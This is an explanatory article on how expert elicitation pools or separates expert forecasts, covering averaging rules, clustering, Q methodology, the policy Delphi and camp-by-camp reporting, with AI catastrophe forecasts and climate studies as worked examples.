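# Reporting Schools of Thought and Cruxes from Expert Elicitation

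## What expert elicitation is and what a single pooled number hides

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities or estimates from experts on an uncertain question. Governments use it when they have to make a decision before the data are available. In 2014, for example, the UK Department of Health was planning for 2035 and wanted to know how many long-term illnesses people aged 85 and over would have by then. Five specialists, among them an epidemiologist and a statistician of chronic disease, met for a day to estimate it. The statistician Anthony O'Hagan, who ran the session, describes it in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019). Practitioners acknowledge that elicitation has limits, and Morgan warns in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* (2014) against treating it as a cheap substitute for doing the research.

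Expert elicitation usually produces a pooled forecast, which is one number or one distribution computed from several people's forecasts. This works tolerably well when the experts roughly agree, but on some questions they don't. Whether artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe this century is an extreme case. Researchers and central banks have tried several ways of publishing the disagreement alongside the pooled forecast or instead of it.

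### What the experts have to provide

In an elicitation, experts give subjective probabilities, which measure how strongly each person believes something. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain tomorrow considers rain as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag that also holds four white ones. The forecaster can give this probability even though tomorrow happens only once. Experts give numbers because two of them can both call an event "unlikely" when one means 30% and the other means 1%.

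For a yes-or-no question, an expert can give a single probability. For a quantity, such as the number of illnesses in 2035, the expert has to give a distribution, which spreads the probability over all the values the quantity might take. Few people can draw a distribution from scratch, so the person running the session (the facilitator) builds it from a few simpler judgments. In O'Hagan's protocol, SHELF, each expert first privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values. The facilitator then asks whether the expert would believe a report that the true value is just outside that range. If so, the expert has to widen it. The expert then gives the median, which they think the true value is equally likely to fall above or below, and the quartiles, which divide each half into two equally likely parts. For example, an expert who gives a median of 6 million and quartiles of 5 and 7.5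 million puts a quarter of the probability below 5 million, a quarter between 5 and 6 million, a quarter between 6 and 7.5 million, and a quarter above 7.5 million. Software then fits a smooth curve to these points.

The questions are ordered to counter known errors. People who name a best guess first tend to stay too close to it, which makes their ranges too narrow. In some studies that asked people for ranges they were 95% sure contained the truth, as few as 65% of the ranges did. People also judge the far ends of a distribution badly. O'Hagan asked trainees to imagine driving a taxi to Heathrow. Some named a journey time they were 95% confident of beating, and others named one they were "almost sure" of beating. Both groups averaged about 90 minutes on their first answer, although the second standard is stricter. This was one small sample, but it suggests why SHELF relies on quartiles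 instead of 95% limits.

### Who gets asked

A domain expert is someone with professional knowledge of the subject, but in a young field the term is used loosely. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts about the risk of human extinction from AI. Most had worked directly on AI risk, and others included machine-learning researchers who had written publicly about it. The team found them through its funders and its own contacts, and doesn't claim that they represent AI experts in general. They probably don't, since 13 of the 21 put the chance of extinction by 2100 above 10%, while the median expert in a 2022 forecasting tournament had put it at 3%.

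The other kind of participant is the superforecaster, a generalist with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. Of the eight superforecasters who rated questions for McCaslin and colleagues, seven were officially designated by the company Good Judgment Inc., and the eighth had a comparable record. The company grew out of the Good Judgment Project, in which some 2,000 people forecast political events online. Superforecasters have shown that they can weigh evidence and make sensible numerical forecasts, but they may know little about the field. Nobody has a record on forecasts for 2100, so when the two groups disagree about that year, past accuracy can't show which one to trust.

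### Two rules for pooling

One way to combine several experts' answers is to have the experts discuss their differences until they settle on a shared judgment. SHELF works this way. Its guidance is to leave out people who hold their opinions too firmly, or to have them send their views in writing, because they make consensus hard to reach. The other way is to collect each expert's answer separately and combine the answers with a formula.

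There are many formulas for pooling experts' answers. In *Aggregating predictions from experts*, McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019) reviewed 53 articles on pooling and found no agreement on which formula is best. Only 22 of the articles scored their forecasts with a formal measure of accuracy, often because the others had no true answer to score against. Some methods give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. Most simple pools weight everyone equally, and two rules for doing so are common.

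The first is the arithmetic mean of probabilities: add up the probabilities and divide by the number of forecasters.

The second is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, *p* / (1 − *p*), so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. The pooled odds, *o*, are the *n*th root of the product of the odds from all *n* forecasts, and the pooled probability is *o* / (1 + *o*). Some authors describe this same method as averaging the logarithms of the odds.

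The choice of pooling method hardly matters for forecasts between, say, 30% and 60%, but it matters a great deal when some forecasts are close to zero. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports forecasts from two groups in a 2023 project. The median forecast of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the "concerned" group and 0.12% in the "skeptical" group. We can pool the two groups by treating each median as one forecast.

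The arithmetic mean is (20% + 0.12%) / 2, or about 10%.

Expressed as odds, 20% is 1 to 4 and 0.12% is about 1 to 832. Their product is about 1 to 3,329, and the square root of that gives a geometric mean of about 1 to 58, or a probability of about 1.7%.

The same two forecasts have now produced two "expert" estimates, one six times the other. Nor do the two rules respond alike when the inputs change:

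| Forecasts pooled | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 20% and 0.012% | 10.0% | 0.5% |
| 40% and 0.12% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| Three forecasts of 20%, one of 0.12% | 15.0% | 6.2% |

If the skeptics cut their estimate to a tenth, the arithmetic mean would barely move, while the geometric mean would fall by about two-thirds. If the concerned group doubled its estimate, the arithmetic mean would double and the geometric mean would rise by a little over half. Inviting more people from one side would also move both means, even if nobody had learned anything new about AI.

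Each rule has its defenders. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, point out that random error tends to pull an average of probabilities toward 50%, because a forecast near zero has more room to err upward than downward. Averaging the log odds arguably avoids this. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and can't tell which to trust. Averaging the log odds gives 3.2%, but the essay recommends the plain average, 5.5%, which is the probability implied by choosing between the experts with a coin toss. Both arguments seem right, but for different situations. The first applies when the forecasts are noisy readings of roughly the same evidence, and the second when one expert is simply wrong. A gap between 20% and 0.12% looks much more like the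 second situation.

### What the reader can't get back

Neither group believes either pooled figure. Ten percent is half the concerned group's median and more than 80 times the skeptical group's. The 1.7% figure is about a twelfth of the concerned median and 14 times the skeptical one. O'Hagan asks whose probability distribution any such aggregate is, and one produced by a formula belongs to no individual. Consensus meetings don't entirely solve this problem, since the agreed curve may be a compromise that no participant believes. Some elicitation specialists would refuse to pool when experts disagree this much.

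A person who receives only the 10% can't tell that there were two groups. Ten experts who all said 10% would have produced the same figure, and so would five who said 5% and five who said 15%. When experts estimate a quantity, the pooled result sometimes shows a split, because averaging two very different distributions can leave a curve with two humps. This can't happen with a yes-or-no question, because the average of two probabilities is just another probability.

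A pooled number also leaves out the experts' reasons. In the AI case, the skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what has tended to happen to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. Neither view of how the world works can be recovered from a figure of 10% (or 1.7%). Good practice can preserve some of this reasoning. SHELF, for instance, includes a written record of the arguments, without names attached, but the record helps only those who have access to it.

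The most important thing a pooled number leaves out for a decision-maker may be which evidence would change the experts' minds. Rosenberg and colleagues found that this evidence was mostly different for the two groups. The concerned group wanted to see whether researchers can make AI systems reliably do what people intend, while the skeptics were watching for lethal new technologies or real demonstrations of AI seeking power. A government that wanted to settle the matter would need to know this before choosing what to study.

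An example about a used car explains the three terms needed here. Ana and Ben share an old car and disagree about whether it will still be running in five years. This is their ultimate question (U), the distant question on which they differ. Ana thinks there is a 70% chance that it will be running, and Ben thinks there is a 20% chance. Next month a mechanic will check the frame for serious rust, and both think there is a 25% chance of finding some. Ana would lower her forecast to 10% if the mechanic finds rust and raise it to 90% if not. These are conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume some other event has or hasn't happened. Their weighted average must equal her overall forecast, and it does: a quarter of 10% plus three-quarters of 90% is 70%. The rust question is a crux (C) for Ana, meaning a question whose answer would change her forecast on U.

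Rust is a much weaker crux for Ben. He thinks the engine is failing, so his estimate would fall to 5% if the frame is rusted and rise only to 25% if it isn't. If the mechanic finds a sound frame, their estimates will be further apart than before, at 90% and 25%, and Ben will want to talk about the engine. Averaging their first answers would have given 45% and left out both the rust and the engine.

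### Other things to publish

Several kinds of output keep more of this information. The simplest is a separate distribution for each camp, meaning a group of experts whose forecasts and reasons are more like each other's than like those of other experts. Besides similar forecasts, members of a camp share a school of thought, a common view of how the world works. A report can also publish individual views without grouping them, as the US Federal Reserve does with its dot plot, a chart that shows each policymaker's interest-rate projection as an unnamed dot.

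An argument map is a diagram of claims and the reasons for and against each, with numbers left out or added later. A list of cruxes gives the questions whose answers would change the experts' minds, ideally with an estimate of how much. A conditional tree arranges such questions in branches, where each answer changes the probability assigned to the ultimate question. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, learning that a person is vaccinated halves their chance of catching a disease, and learning that they have been exposed then multiplies it by 3.5. In scenario-conditional forecasts, every expert gives probabilities assuming the same described future, such as one in which AI advances very fast. Two people who disagree about 2100 can then find out whether they expect different futures or different outcomes within the same future.

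## How camps of experts are identified

Before researchers can publish a separate forecast for each camp, they have to decide which experts belong to which. They can do this before asking any questions, by recruiting people with known positions or sorting them by profession, or afterwards, by grouping people according to their answers. The choice matters because some of these methods will produce two camps whether or not the experts fall into two.

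### Grouping by position, job or forecast

An organiser who recruits by stated position decides which positions to represent, then uses records such as articles, interviews or earlier forecasts to find people who hold them. The 2023 project on AI risk recruited its concerned and skeptical groups by position. This works well for staging an argument because both sides are included. But the organiser assumes from the start that there are two sides and leaves out people in the middle, so the gap between the two groups can't show how divided the whole field is.

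Sorting experts by profession requires only their job titles, but colleagues often disagree. *Perspectives on innovation of the diagnostic process in general practice* makes this point in explaining why its researchers didn't group people by role. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of forecasts about AI, found only small differences between economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy experts. The experts on the panel still disagree a great deal, and a report that split them by profession would miss most of that disagreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of the total variation in forecasts to disagreement between individuals and the other half to each individual's own uncertainty.

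The third method is to rank the experts by forecast and compare the highest with the lowest. LEAP asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The figure was 81% for the top quarter of experts and 30% for the bottom quarter. These figures show how widely opinion ranged, but they aren't evidence of camps. If 100 experts gave 100 different forecasts, from 1% to 100%, the top quarter would average 88% and the bottom quarter 13%, even though the forecasts were evenly spread. This method also leaves out the middle half of the experts, and an expert in the top quarter on mathematics may be in the bottom quarter on jobs.

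### Clustering the answers

Clustering is a family of statistical methods that group people whose answers are similar on several questions at once. The analyst starts with a table that has a row for each expert and a column for each question. Here are six invented experts, who have rated their agreement with two statements from 0 to 10:

| Expert | "Future AI will have goals of its own" | "We can always switch AI off" |
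|---|---|---|
| Iris | 9 | 2 |
| Joel | 8 | 1 |
| Kay | 8 | 3 |
| Leo | 2 | 8 |
| Mona | 3 | 9 |
| Ned | 1 | 7 |

A common method is *k*-means, where *k* is the number of clusters. The analyst picks *k*, say two, and chooses two experts at random as the starting centres. Suppose these are Iris and Kay, which is a bad start because they nearly agree. Everyone else joins the nearer centre, as measured by the sum of the squared differences on each question. Joel is at 1 + 1 = 2 from Iris and 0 + 4 = 4 from Kay, so he joins Iris. Leo, Mona and Ned are far from both but a little nearer to Kay, so they join her.

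Next, the software replaces each centre with the average of its group. Iris and Joel average 8.5 and 1.5, while Kay's group averages 3.5 and 6.75. Kay is now 2.5 from the first centre and about 34 from her own, so she moves. The new averages are 8.3 and 2 for Iris, Joel and Kay, and 2 and 8 for the other three. Everyone is now nearest to their own group's centre, so the procedure stops. Worse starting centres can leave it stuck on a poor grouping, so analysts run it many times and keep the best result.

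The method will find as many clusters as the analyst requests, so the analyst has to choose the number, *k*. The usual approach is to try several values of *k* and, for each, add up every expert's squared distance from the centre of their cluster. This total shrinks with each extra cluster and reaches zero when every expert has their own, so the smallest total doesn't indicate the best *k*. Analysts look for the point after which adding clusters reduces the total only slightly. The first column of totals below is for the six experts above. The second is for another invented panel, whose six members answered 10 and 0, 8 and 2, 6 and 4, 4 and 6, 2 and 8, and 0 and 10.

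| Number of clusters | Total for the first panel | Total for the second panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120.8 | 140 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 32 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 12 |

Going from one cluster to two removes 94% of the total in the first panel and 77% in the second. Although 77% is a large drop, it isn't evidence of two camps. The experts in the second panel are evenly spaced, and splitting any large, evenly spaced line of opinion in half removes about 75%. A drop is evidence of camps only if it's clearly bigger than an even spread would give. The gap statistic makes this kind of comparison.

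Looking at the people near the border also helps. In the second panel, the expert who answered 6 and 4 is equally close to the nearest member of their own "camp" and to the expert across the line who answered 4 and 6. The member of their camp who answered 10 and 0 is farther away. The silhouette score measures this. It is a person's average distance from the other cluster minus their average distance from the rest of their own, divided by the larger of the two distances. Kay scores 0.78, well inside her group, while the expert who answered 6 and 4 scores 0.25.

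A less obvious choice is how to scale the answers. If one question asks for a year and another for a probability, differences in the years will outweigh differences in the probabilities unless the analyst first puts both on a common scale. The scale also affects which probabilities count as close. Forecasts of 0.12% and 3% are under three percentage points apart, while 20% and 40% are twenty points apart. Measured by odds, the first pair differ by a factor of about 26 and the second by less than 3. An analyst who clusters percentages will therefore group the two low forecasters together, but clustering log odds may well separate them.

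### Q methodology

Another way to compare experts is by what matters most to them. In Q methodology, each participant ranks a set of statements against one another, and the analyst looks for people with similar rankings.

The psychologist William Stephenson proposed the underlying idea in a letter to *Nature*, *Technique of Factor Analysis* (1935). Factor analysis explains many correlations by a few hidden "factors". Psychologists gave a group of people several tests and correlated the tests. If pupils who did well at algebra also did well at geometry, a common ability might explain both. Stephenson suggested correlating the people instead. Each person would rate the same collection of essays, pictures or other items, and the analyst would correlate the ratings of each pair of people.

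In a modern study, the participants place the statements on a grid with a fixed number of spaces in each column, few at the extremes and more in the middle. Because everyone fills the same grid, nobody can strongly agree with everything. A toy version, with five statements and one space per column, shows the arithmetic:

| Statement | Iris | Joel | Leo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +1 | −2 |
| 2 | +1 | +2 | −1 |
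| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| 5 | −2 | −2 | +1 |

The correlation between two people is the sum of the products of their scores on each statement, divided by 10, which is the sum of either person's squared scores. It is 0.9 for Iris and Joel, −0.9 for Iris and Leo, and −0.8 for Joel and Leo. Factor analysis would summarise these correlations with one typical ranking, which Iris and Joel follow and Leo nearly reverses. With more people and statements, the summary usually needs several typical rankings, and each is a candidate school of thought.

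Q studies of AI policy are starting to appear. The programme of the Q Conference (2026) lists one by Layton and Clausen on school administrators' views of AI governance. In an earlier Q study, *Perspectives about artificial moral agents*, Martinho, Poulsen and colleagues (2021) examined how AI ethicists differ over machines that make moral decisions. They collected 203 statements from scientific and popular articles and cut them to 45. One was that a computer program could never be a moral agent in its own right because it lacks free will. They invited 277 scholars, and 50 of them sorted the statements into 11 columns from −5 to +5 and commented on their extreme choices.

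The analysis identified five perspectives. Two of them hold that moral machines are permissible under existing moral theories, and both place the free-will statement at −5, but they disagree about whether a machine should be uncertain about morality. One holds that it should be certain, while the other holds that a machine committed to the wrong principles is dangerous. A survey that asked only whether to build such machines would have grouped the two together.

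The choice of five factors was partly a matter of judgment. Martinho and colleagues tried different numbers of factors and counted the "defining sorts" for each factor, meaning the rankings that clearly followed that factor and no other. They chose the smallest number of factors that gave each one at least three defining sorts. The five factors had 13, 9, 8, 9 and 3, so 8 of the 50 scholars did not define any factor. Being able to leave participants out is an advantage over *k*-means, which has to assign everyone to a cluster.

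Other researchers use a looser rule. *Identifying the Barriers to Human-Centered Design in the Workplace* (2024) describes it as good practice for each factor to have at least two defining sorts and an eigenvalue above 1, which means that the factor accounts for more variation than one average participant. The eigenvalue test is weak, because fifty people who sorted 45 statements at random would produce many factors that passed it. A further check is to repeat the analysis, leaving out a different participant each time. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) did this with 35 people and found that its three factors barely changed. This shows that no single person was responsible for a factor, but an even spread of opinion could pass the same check. *Different roles of electromagnetic field experts when giving policy advice* describes a "limited number of distinct clusters" as a feature of any issue.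 Q methodology assumes this, and the analysis doesn't test it.

The counts also don't measure how popular each view is, because Q researchers choose participants for variety. Thirteen defining sorts against three doesn't mean that the first perspective is four times as common among ethicists, a point Martinho and colleagues also make. Weighting camps by size would require a separate, representative survey.

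### The policy Delphi

The policy Delphi is a way to draw out opposing positions and the reasons for them. It grew out of the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, created in the 1950s. *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975) defines Delphi broadly as a way of structuring a group's communication so that the group can deal with a complex problem. A small team sends out a questionnaire, summarises the answers without names, and sends a new questionnaire that lets people reconsider. Most Delphi studies aim for agreement, but the policy Delphi, which Murray Turoff proposed in 1970 for policy questions, aims to find the strongest arguments on each side and leaves the decision to someone else.

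*The Future of Space Activities and Preservation on Mars* (2023) lists Turoff's six phases. The organisers formulate the issues, set out the options, collect the participants' initial positions and identify the disagreements. Participants then give the assumptions and facts behind their positions, assess one another's reasons as a group, and reconsider the options.

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used the method on European AI policy in 2024. Of the 203 people invited from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions, 22 answered the first round and 19 the second, but only 12 answered both. Participants rated how likely and how desirable various developments were, and explained their ratings. Some disagreements were clear from the comments. One participant found the EU's AI Act too complex and its definitions too broad, while others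 thought the same breadth would let the law adapt.

However, the study left out much of what makes a policy Delphi work. In the second round, Ojanen and colleagues asked mostly new questions, shared only general findings from the first round, and admitted new participants. They did this to gather a wider range of policy ideas, but as a result participants couldn't assess and respond to one another's reasons in detail.

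Their measure of agreement can't reveal camps either. They recorded "no consensus" if fewer than 60% of answers fell on two neighbouring points of a five-point scale. A panel split evenly between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" would score 50%, and one spread evenly over all five points would score 40%, so both would count as "no consensus". On whether the EU should regulate chips and computing power directly, the answers from strong disagreement to strong agreement were 5%, 16%, 21%, 37% and 21%, which looks like scattered opinion with a lean toward yes. Finding out whether the same people kept taking the same side would require clustering the individual answers across questions, and 12 people with two rounds of answers are too few for much confidence in the result.

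### Are there "tool" and "agent" camps?

The best-known recent claim about camps among AI experts comes from Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning and reported two worldviews, one in which AI is a controllable tool and another in which it is an uncontrollable agent.

The survey first asked how well participants knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Participants then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), read one of four short passages chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Field based the statements on common objections that Claude,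 Anthropic's language model, had helped extract from 42 interviews with AI researchers. Participants also said how soon they thought people should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

To derive the worldviews, Field correlated the statements and linked any two whose correlation was statistically significant and at least 0.25. The "tool" view consisted of the statements that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people overstate catastrophic risks, and that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI. The "agent" view consisted of the statements that drives for self-preservation will emerge and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

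This procedure grouped statements rather than people, as ordinary factor analysis does and as Stephenson's reversed method does not. It doesn't count how many experts hold each view, and it can't establish that there are two camps. In the evenly spread panel above, the two statements have a correlation of −1 even though there are no camps.

Some of Field's other numbers suggest a good deal of overlap. Before the reading, 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, a "tool" belief, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, an "agent" belief. These add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both. The answers also weren't concentrated at the two ends of the scale. An even spread over a five-point scale has a standard deviation of 1.41, and none of the nine statements had one above 1.32. Milder camps, centred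 on "agree" and "disagree", are still possible, and clustering the 111 rows of answers would be a simple way to look for them.

The survey's two most quoted figures need some care because Field's abstract and results report them differently. The share who agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks is 78% in the abstract and 77% in the results, a trivial difference. The abstract also reports that only 21% had "heard of" instrumental convergence. In the results, 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it.

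Field suggests that much of the skepticism comes from not knowing the arguments, and the survey partly supports this. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. The gap was smaller for "instrumental convergence". Of those who knew that term well, 29% thought future AIs would be mere tools, compared with 41% of the others. Knowing the term had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Since 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge, as instrumental convergence predicts, at least some participants must have accepted the idea without knowing its name.

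Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The randomly assigned reading passages could have separated the two explanations, but they had no significant effect. This is only weak evidence against Field's suggestion, because the passages were short and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey. Familiarity seems to explain a small part of the disagreement. Different models of what AI will be could explain more, but the survey doesn't test this directly. A better test would be to teach both sides the same arguments until they know them equally well, then measure how much they still disagree.

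The sample limits all of these findings. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. People interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. The safety researchers differed sharply from the others, averaging 1.57 on whether people overstate the risks, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry staff. But there were very few of them, and most came from the same Cambridge fellowship as Field. The percentages for each occupation are consistent with a total of 86 people, 8 of them safety researchers, and the safety researchers' averages are all consistent with answers from seven people.

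LEAP has much better material for finding camps. Its members answer many questions over three years, and Murphy and colleagues have already used 1.7 million words of their written reasons to describe the main arguments for fast and slow progress. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel, it planned to look for "schools of thought" among the forecasters. It doesn't appear to have published that analysis yet, although by June 2026 the panel had reached its eighth wave of questions, covered in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

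## Reporting a separate distribution for each camp

The simplest way to keep a disagreement visible is to publish each side's forecasts separately. Climate researchers did something close to this in the 1990s, when they put every expert's answer on one chart. Much of the argument about whether to combine experts' answers comes from their work.

### Sixteen climate scientists

In 1995 Morgan and the physicist David Keith published the results of interviews with 16 leading American climate scientists. One question was about climate sensitivity, meaning how much the global average temperature would eventually rise if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled.

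Morgan starts his interviews with the extremes, as SHELF does, and asks for the best estimate last. In between, he names particular values and asks how likely the true value is to fall above or below each one, and the answers give a distribution. He usually brings a junior researcher who has just reviewed the literature and can point out where an answer conflicts with published work. Sometimes the expert has forgotten the conflicting study, but more often the expert knows it and distrusts its measurements, so two experts can read the same papers and still disagree.

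The published chart has a row for each scientist. A line shows the full range of values the scientist considered possible, a box shows the middle half of the distribution, and dots mark the best estimate and the mean. On climate sensitivity, all but one of the rows look much alike. An average would have hidden the exception. If, hypothetically, 15 experts expected 3°C and one expected 0.5°C, the average would be 2.8°C, with no sign that one expert disagreed.

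A second chart covers the temperature difference between the poles and the equator. The answers were much more scattered here, and the scientists disagreed even about whether the difference would grow or shrink. Averaging their answers can give a figure near zero, which a reader would take as a forecast of no change. The quantities in the two charts are closely related, but climate scientists had discussed the first far more widely, so some of their agreement on it may have come from knowing the same published figure.

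*Best Practice Approaches for Characterizing, Communicating, and Incorporating Scientific Uncertainty* (2009), a U.S. Climate Change Science Program report on which Morgan was also the lead author, compares a later set of interviews with an official consensus. In the 2005 interviews, 24 specialists estimated how much airborne particles alter the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and gives off. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, published its own range soon afterwards. Thirteen of the 24 gave more than a 5% chance to values below the IPCC's range, and seven did so for values above it. The IPCC's agreed range was therefore narrower than many of the specialists thought justified. The IPCC had warned its authors in its guidance that groups tend to converge on a value and become overconfident in it.

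### The case against combining

A year after the climate interviews came out, Keith (1996) argued in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* that the share of experts who hold a view isn't the probability that the view is right. An equal-weight average treats the two as the same. If 30 experts are certain of one theory and 10 are certain of another, the average gives the second theory a 25% chance only because a quarter of the experts believe it.

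How strongly a majority supports a theory depends on how its members reached their view. Suppose two theories seem equally likely at the outset and any one expert has a 60% chance of picking the right one. If 16 experts choose independently and split 15 to 1, a 94% majority, the odds that the majority is right are about 290 to 1. But if the 15 all learned the theory from the same teacher, and their choices amount to one independent judgment, the same 94% majority has only even odds of being right.

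The way organisers choose experts makes the share even less informative. Morgan tries to include every major perspective in a field, as Q researchers do, so a theory with very few supporters may still be represented. The Climate Change Science Program's report adds that an expert who disagrees with all the others may be right.

Keith also argued that analysts may average parameters but not models. A parameter is a number inside a description of the world that the experts share. If two engineers agree that a river will overflow its banks, and one expects 1 metre of water in the town and the other 1.4, then 1.2 metres is a sensible compromise. But suppose they disagree about the cause of the flood. Rosa expects the river to overflow slowly and leave 1 metre of water, while Tom expects an old dam to burst and send down 5 metres of fast water. A flood wall built to their average of 3 metres would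 be far higher than necessary if Rosa is right, and would be under water if Tom is.

Averaging the inputs first also distorts the damage estimate. Rosa expects £1 million of damage and Tom expects £25 million, which average £13 million, but an analyst who averages the inputs first will multiply 3 metres by £3 million per metre and get £9 million. Morgan advises against ever combining experts' distributions that will then go into a non-linear model, a calculation whose output doesn't change in simple proportion to its inputs. This advice is slightly stronger than the arithmetic requires. With only one uncertain input, averaging the full distributions gives the same average result as running the model for each expert and averaging at the end. With two or more, pooling each input separately creates combinations that nobody believes in, such as Tom's 5 metres of water at Rosa's £1 million per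 metre.

Morgan shares O'Hagan's worry that a combined distribution may not represent any expert's beliefs, and generally prefers to display the range of judgments. The Climate Change Science Program's report gives a more practical rule. If the experts' distributions overlap a good deal, the method of combining them hardly matters. If there is little overlap because the experts belong to different schools of thought, it is often best to run the whole analysis separately for each school. The decision-maker can then see whether the disagreement would change the decision.

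### The case for combining

The main argument for pooling is accuracy. If two people guess 6 and 12 and the truth is 10, they miss by 4 and 2, while their average, 9, misses by only 1. When both guesses are too high the benefit is smaller, but there is a general guarantee: the squared error of the average is never larger than the average of the individual squared errors. The guarantee doesn't extend to beating the best individual. The practical benefit can be large. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the short-range questions from its 2022 tournament on existential risk, it found that the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasters by about one standard deviation, as it reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

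This is a good answer to the complaint that no expert believes the pooled forecast, because someone who wants the smallest expected error has no reason to care. But the pooled forecast doesn't help the town choose a wall, because the depth with the smallest average error may still be a useless height to build to.

The accuracy argument also depends on what the analyst averages. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) examined a large set of expert forecasts with known outcomes and found that single-number forecasts miss by enormous amounts often enough that adding experts can make the average worse. When experts give full probability distributions, adding experts and making the panel more diverse both help. Cooke therefore recommends pooling distributions and never pooling single-number estimates of a quantity.

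Roger Cooke is also the best-known advocate of weighting experts by performance. In his Classical Model, experts first answer test questions from their own field to which the analyst knows the answers. For each question, they give a low value that they think the truth has only a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that they think it has only a 5% chance of exceeding. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find that about one true answer falls below the low value, nine between the low value and the median, nine between the median and the high value, and one above the high value. Experts get more weight if their results come close to this pattern and their ranges are narrow enough to be informative. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report that scientists used the method to support decisions during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat, and that others have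 applied it to public health and civil aviation. They also cite tests of the method on 33 professional studies.

Performance weights address Keith's point about headcounts, since ten poorly calibrated experts can count for less than one good one. Researchers quoted in the University of Cambridge's *Experts Only* argue for such weights because they think only testing, not qualifications or experience, separates good experts from poor ones. But a 2008 draft of the U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* notes that some decision scientists doubt the weighting is wise. The method works best where the test questions closely resemble the real one. It therefore suits volcanologists, who can test each other on past eruptions, better than experts on human extinction, which has no past cases to ask about.

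Earthquake engineers use another method, which addresses Keith's objection to averaging models. Safety analysts for a power station need to know how often the ground will shake hard enough to damage it, and seismologists have rival models of this. In the procedure that Robert Budnitz and colleagues developed in the 1990s, supporters of each model present and defend it before a panel. The panel members evaluate all the models, including any they favour, and advise on a composite that represents the views of the whole scientific community. A facilitator assembles the final distribution and shares responsibility for it with the panel. The work can take weeks of the experts' time.

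Analysts usually build such a composite as a tree, with a weighted branch for each model. They carry each model through the whole calculation and combine only the results. If the panel in the flood example gave Rosa's theory a weight of 80% and Tom's 20%, the expected damage would be 0.8 × £1 million + 0.2 × £25 million, or £5.8 million. The calculation never assumes a 3-metre flood. The weights are still judgments, but they come from people who have heard the arguments, which is better than counting supporters. The tree also contains everything needed to report each school separately, so analysts can publish those results alongside the composite.

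The remaining argument for pooling is that some analyses need a single input. A cost-benefit calculation that ends in one recommendation has to weigh the camps somehow. Keith replies that difficulty in combining experts should be a warning to choose a different kind of analysis. He thought climate economists too often did calculations suited to a benevolent world dictator, when their real audiences needed something less all-encompassing. His reply is persuasive for climate policy, where many governments make many decisions, but less so for an engineer who has to specify the thickness of one wall. Even then, the engineer can usually run the calculation separately for each camp and apply the weights at the end, which lets everyone see how the weights affect the result.

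### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

The best-known case of separate reporting on AI risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts, most of them specialists in AI, nuclear war, biological threats or other dangers to humanity.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the design, in which participants first made their own forecasts on 59 questions. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and after more debate the participants submitted individual forecasts again. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the process.

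The organisers could not pay forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so they used reciprocal scoring, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) discusses as a way to reward effort on such distant questions. Participants predicted what other participants would forecast, and earned more the closer they came. They could also earn bonuses for writing persuasive reasons. The participants who were best at predicting others gave lower estimates of every risk. They may have been better forecasters generally, but reciprocal scoring can't confirm this because it measures knowledge of other people's opinions.

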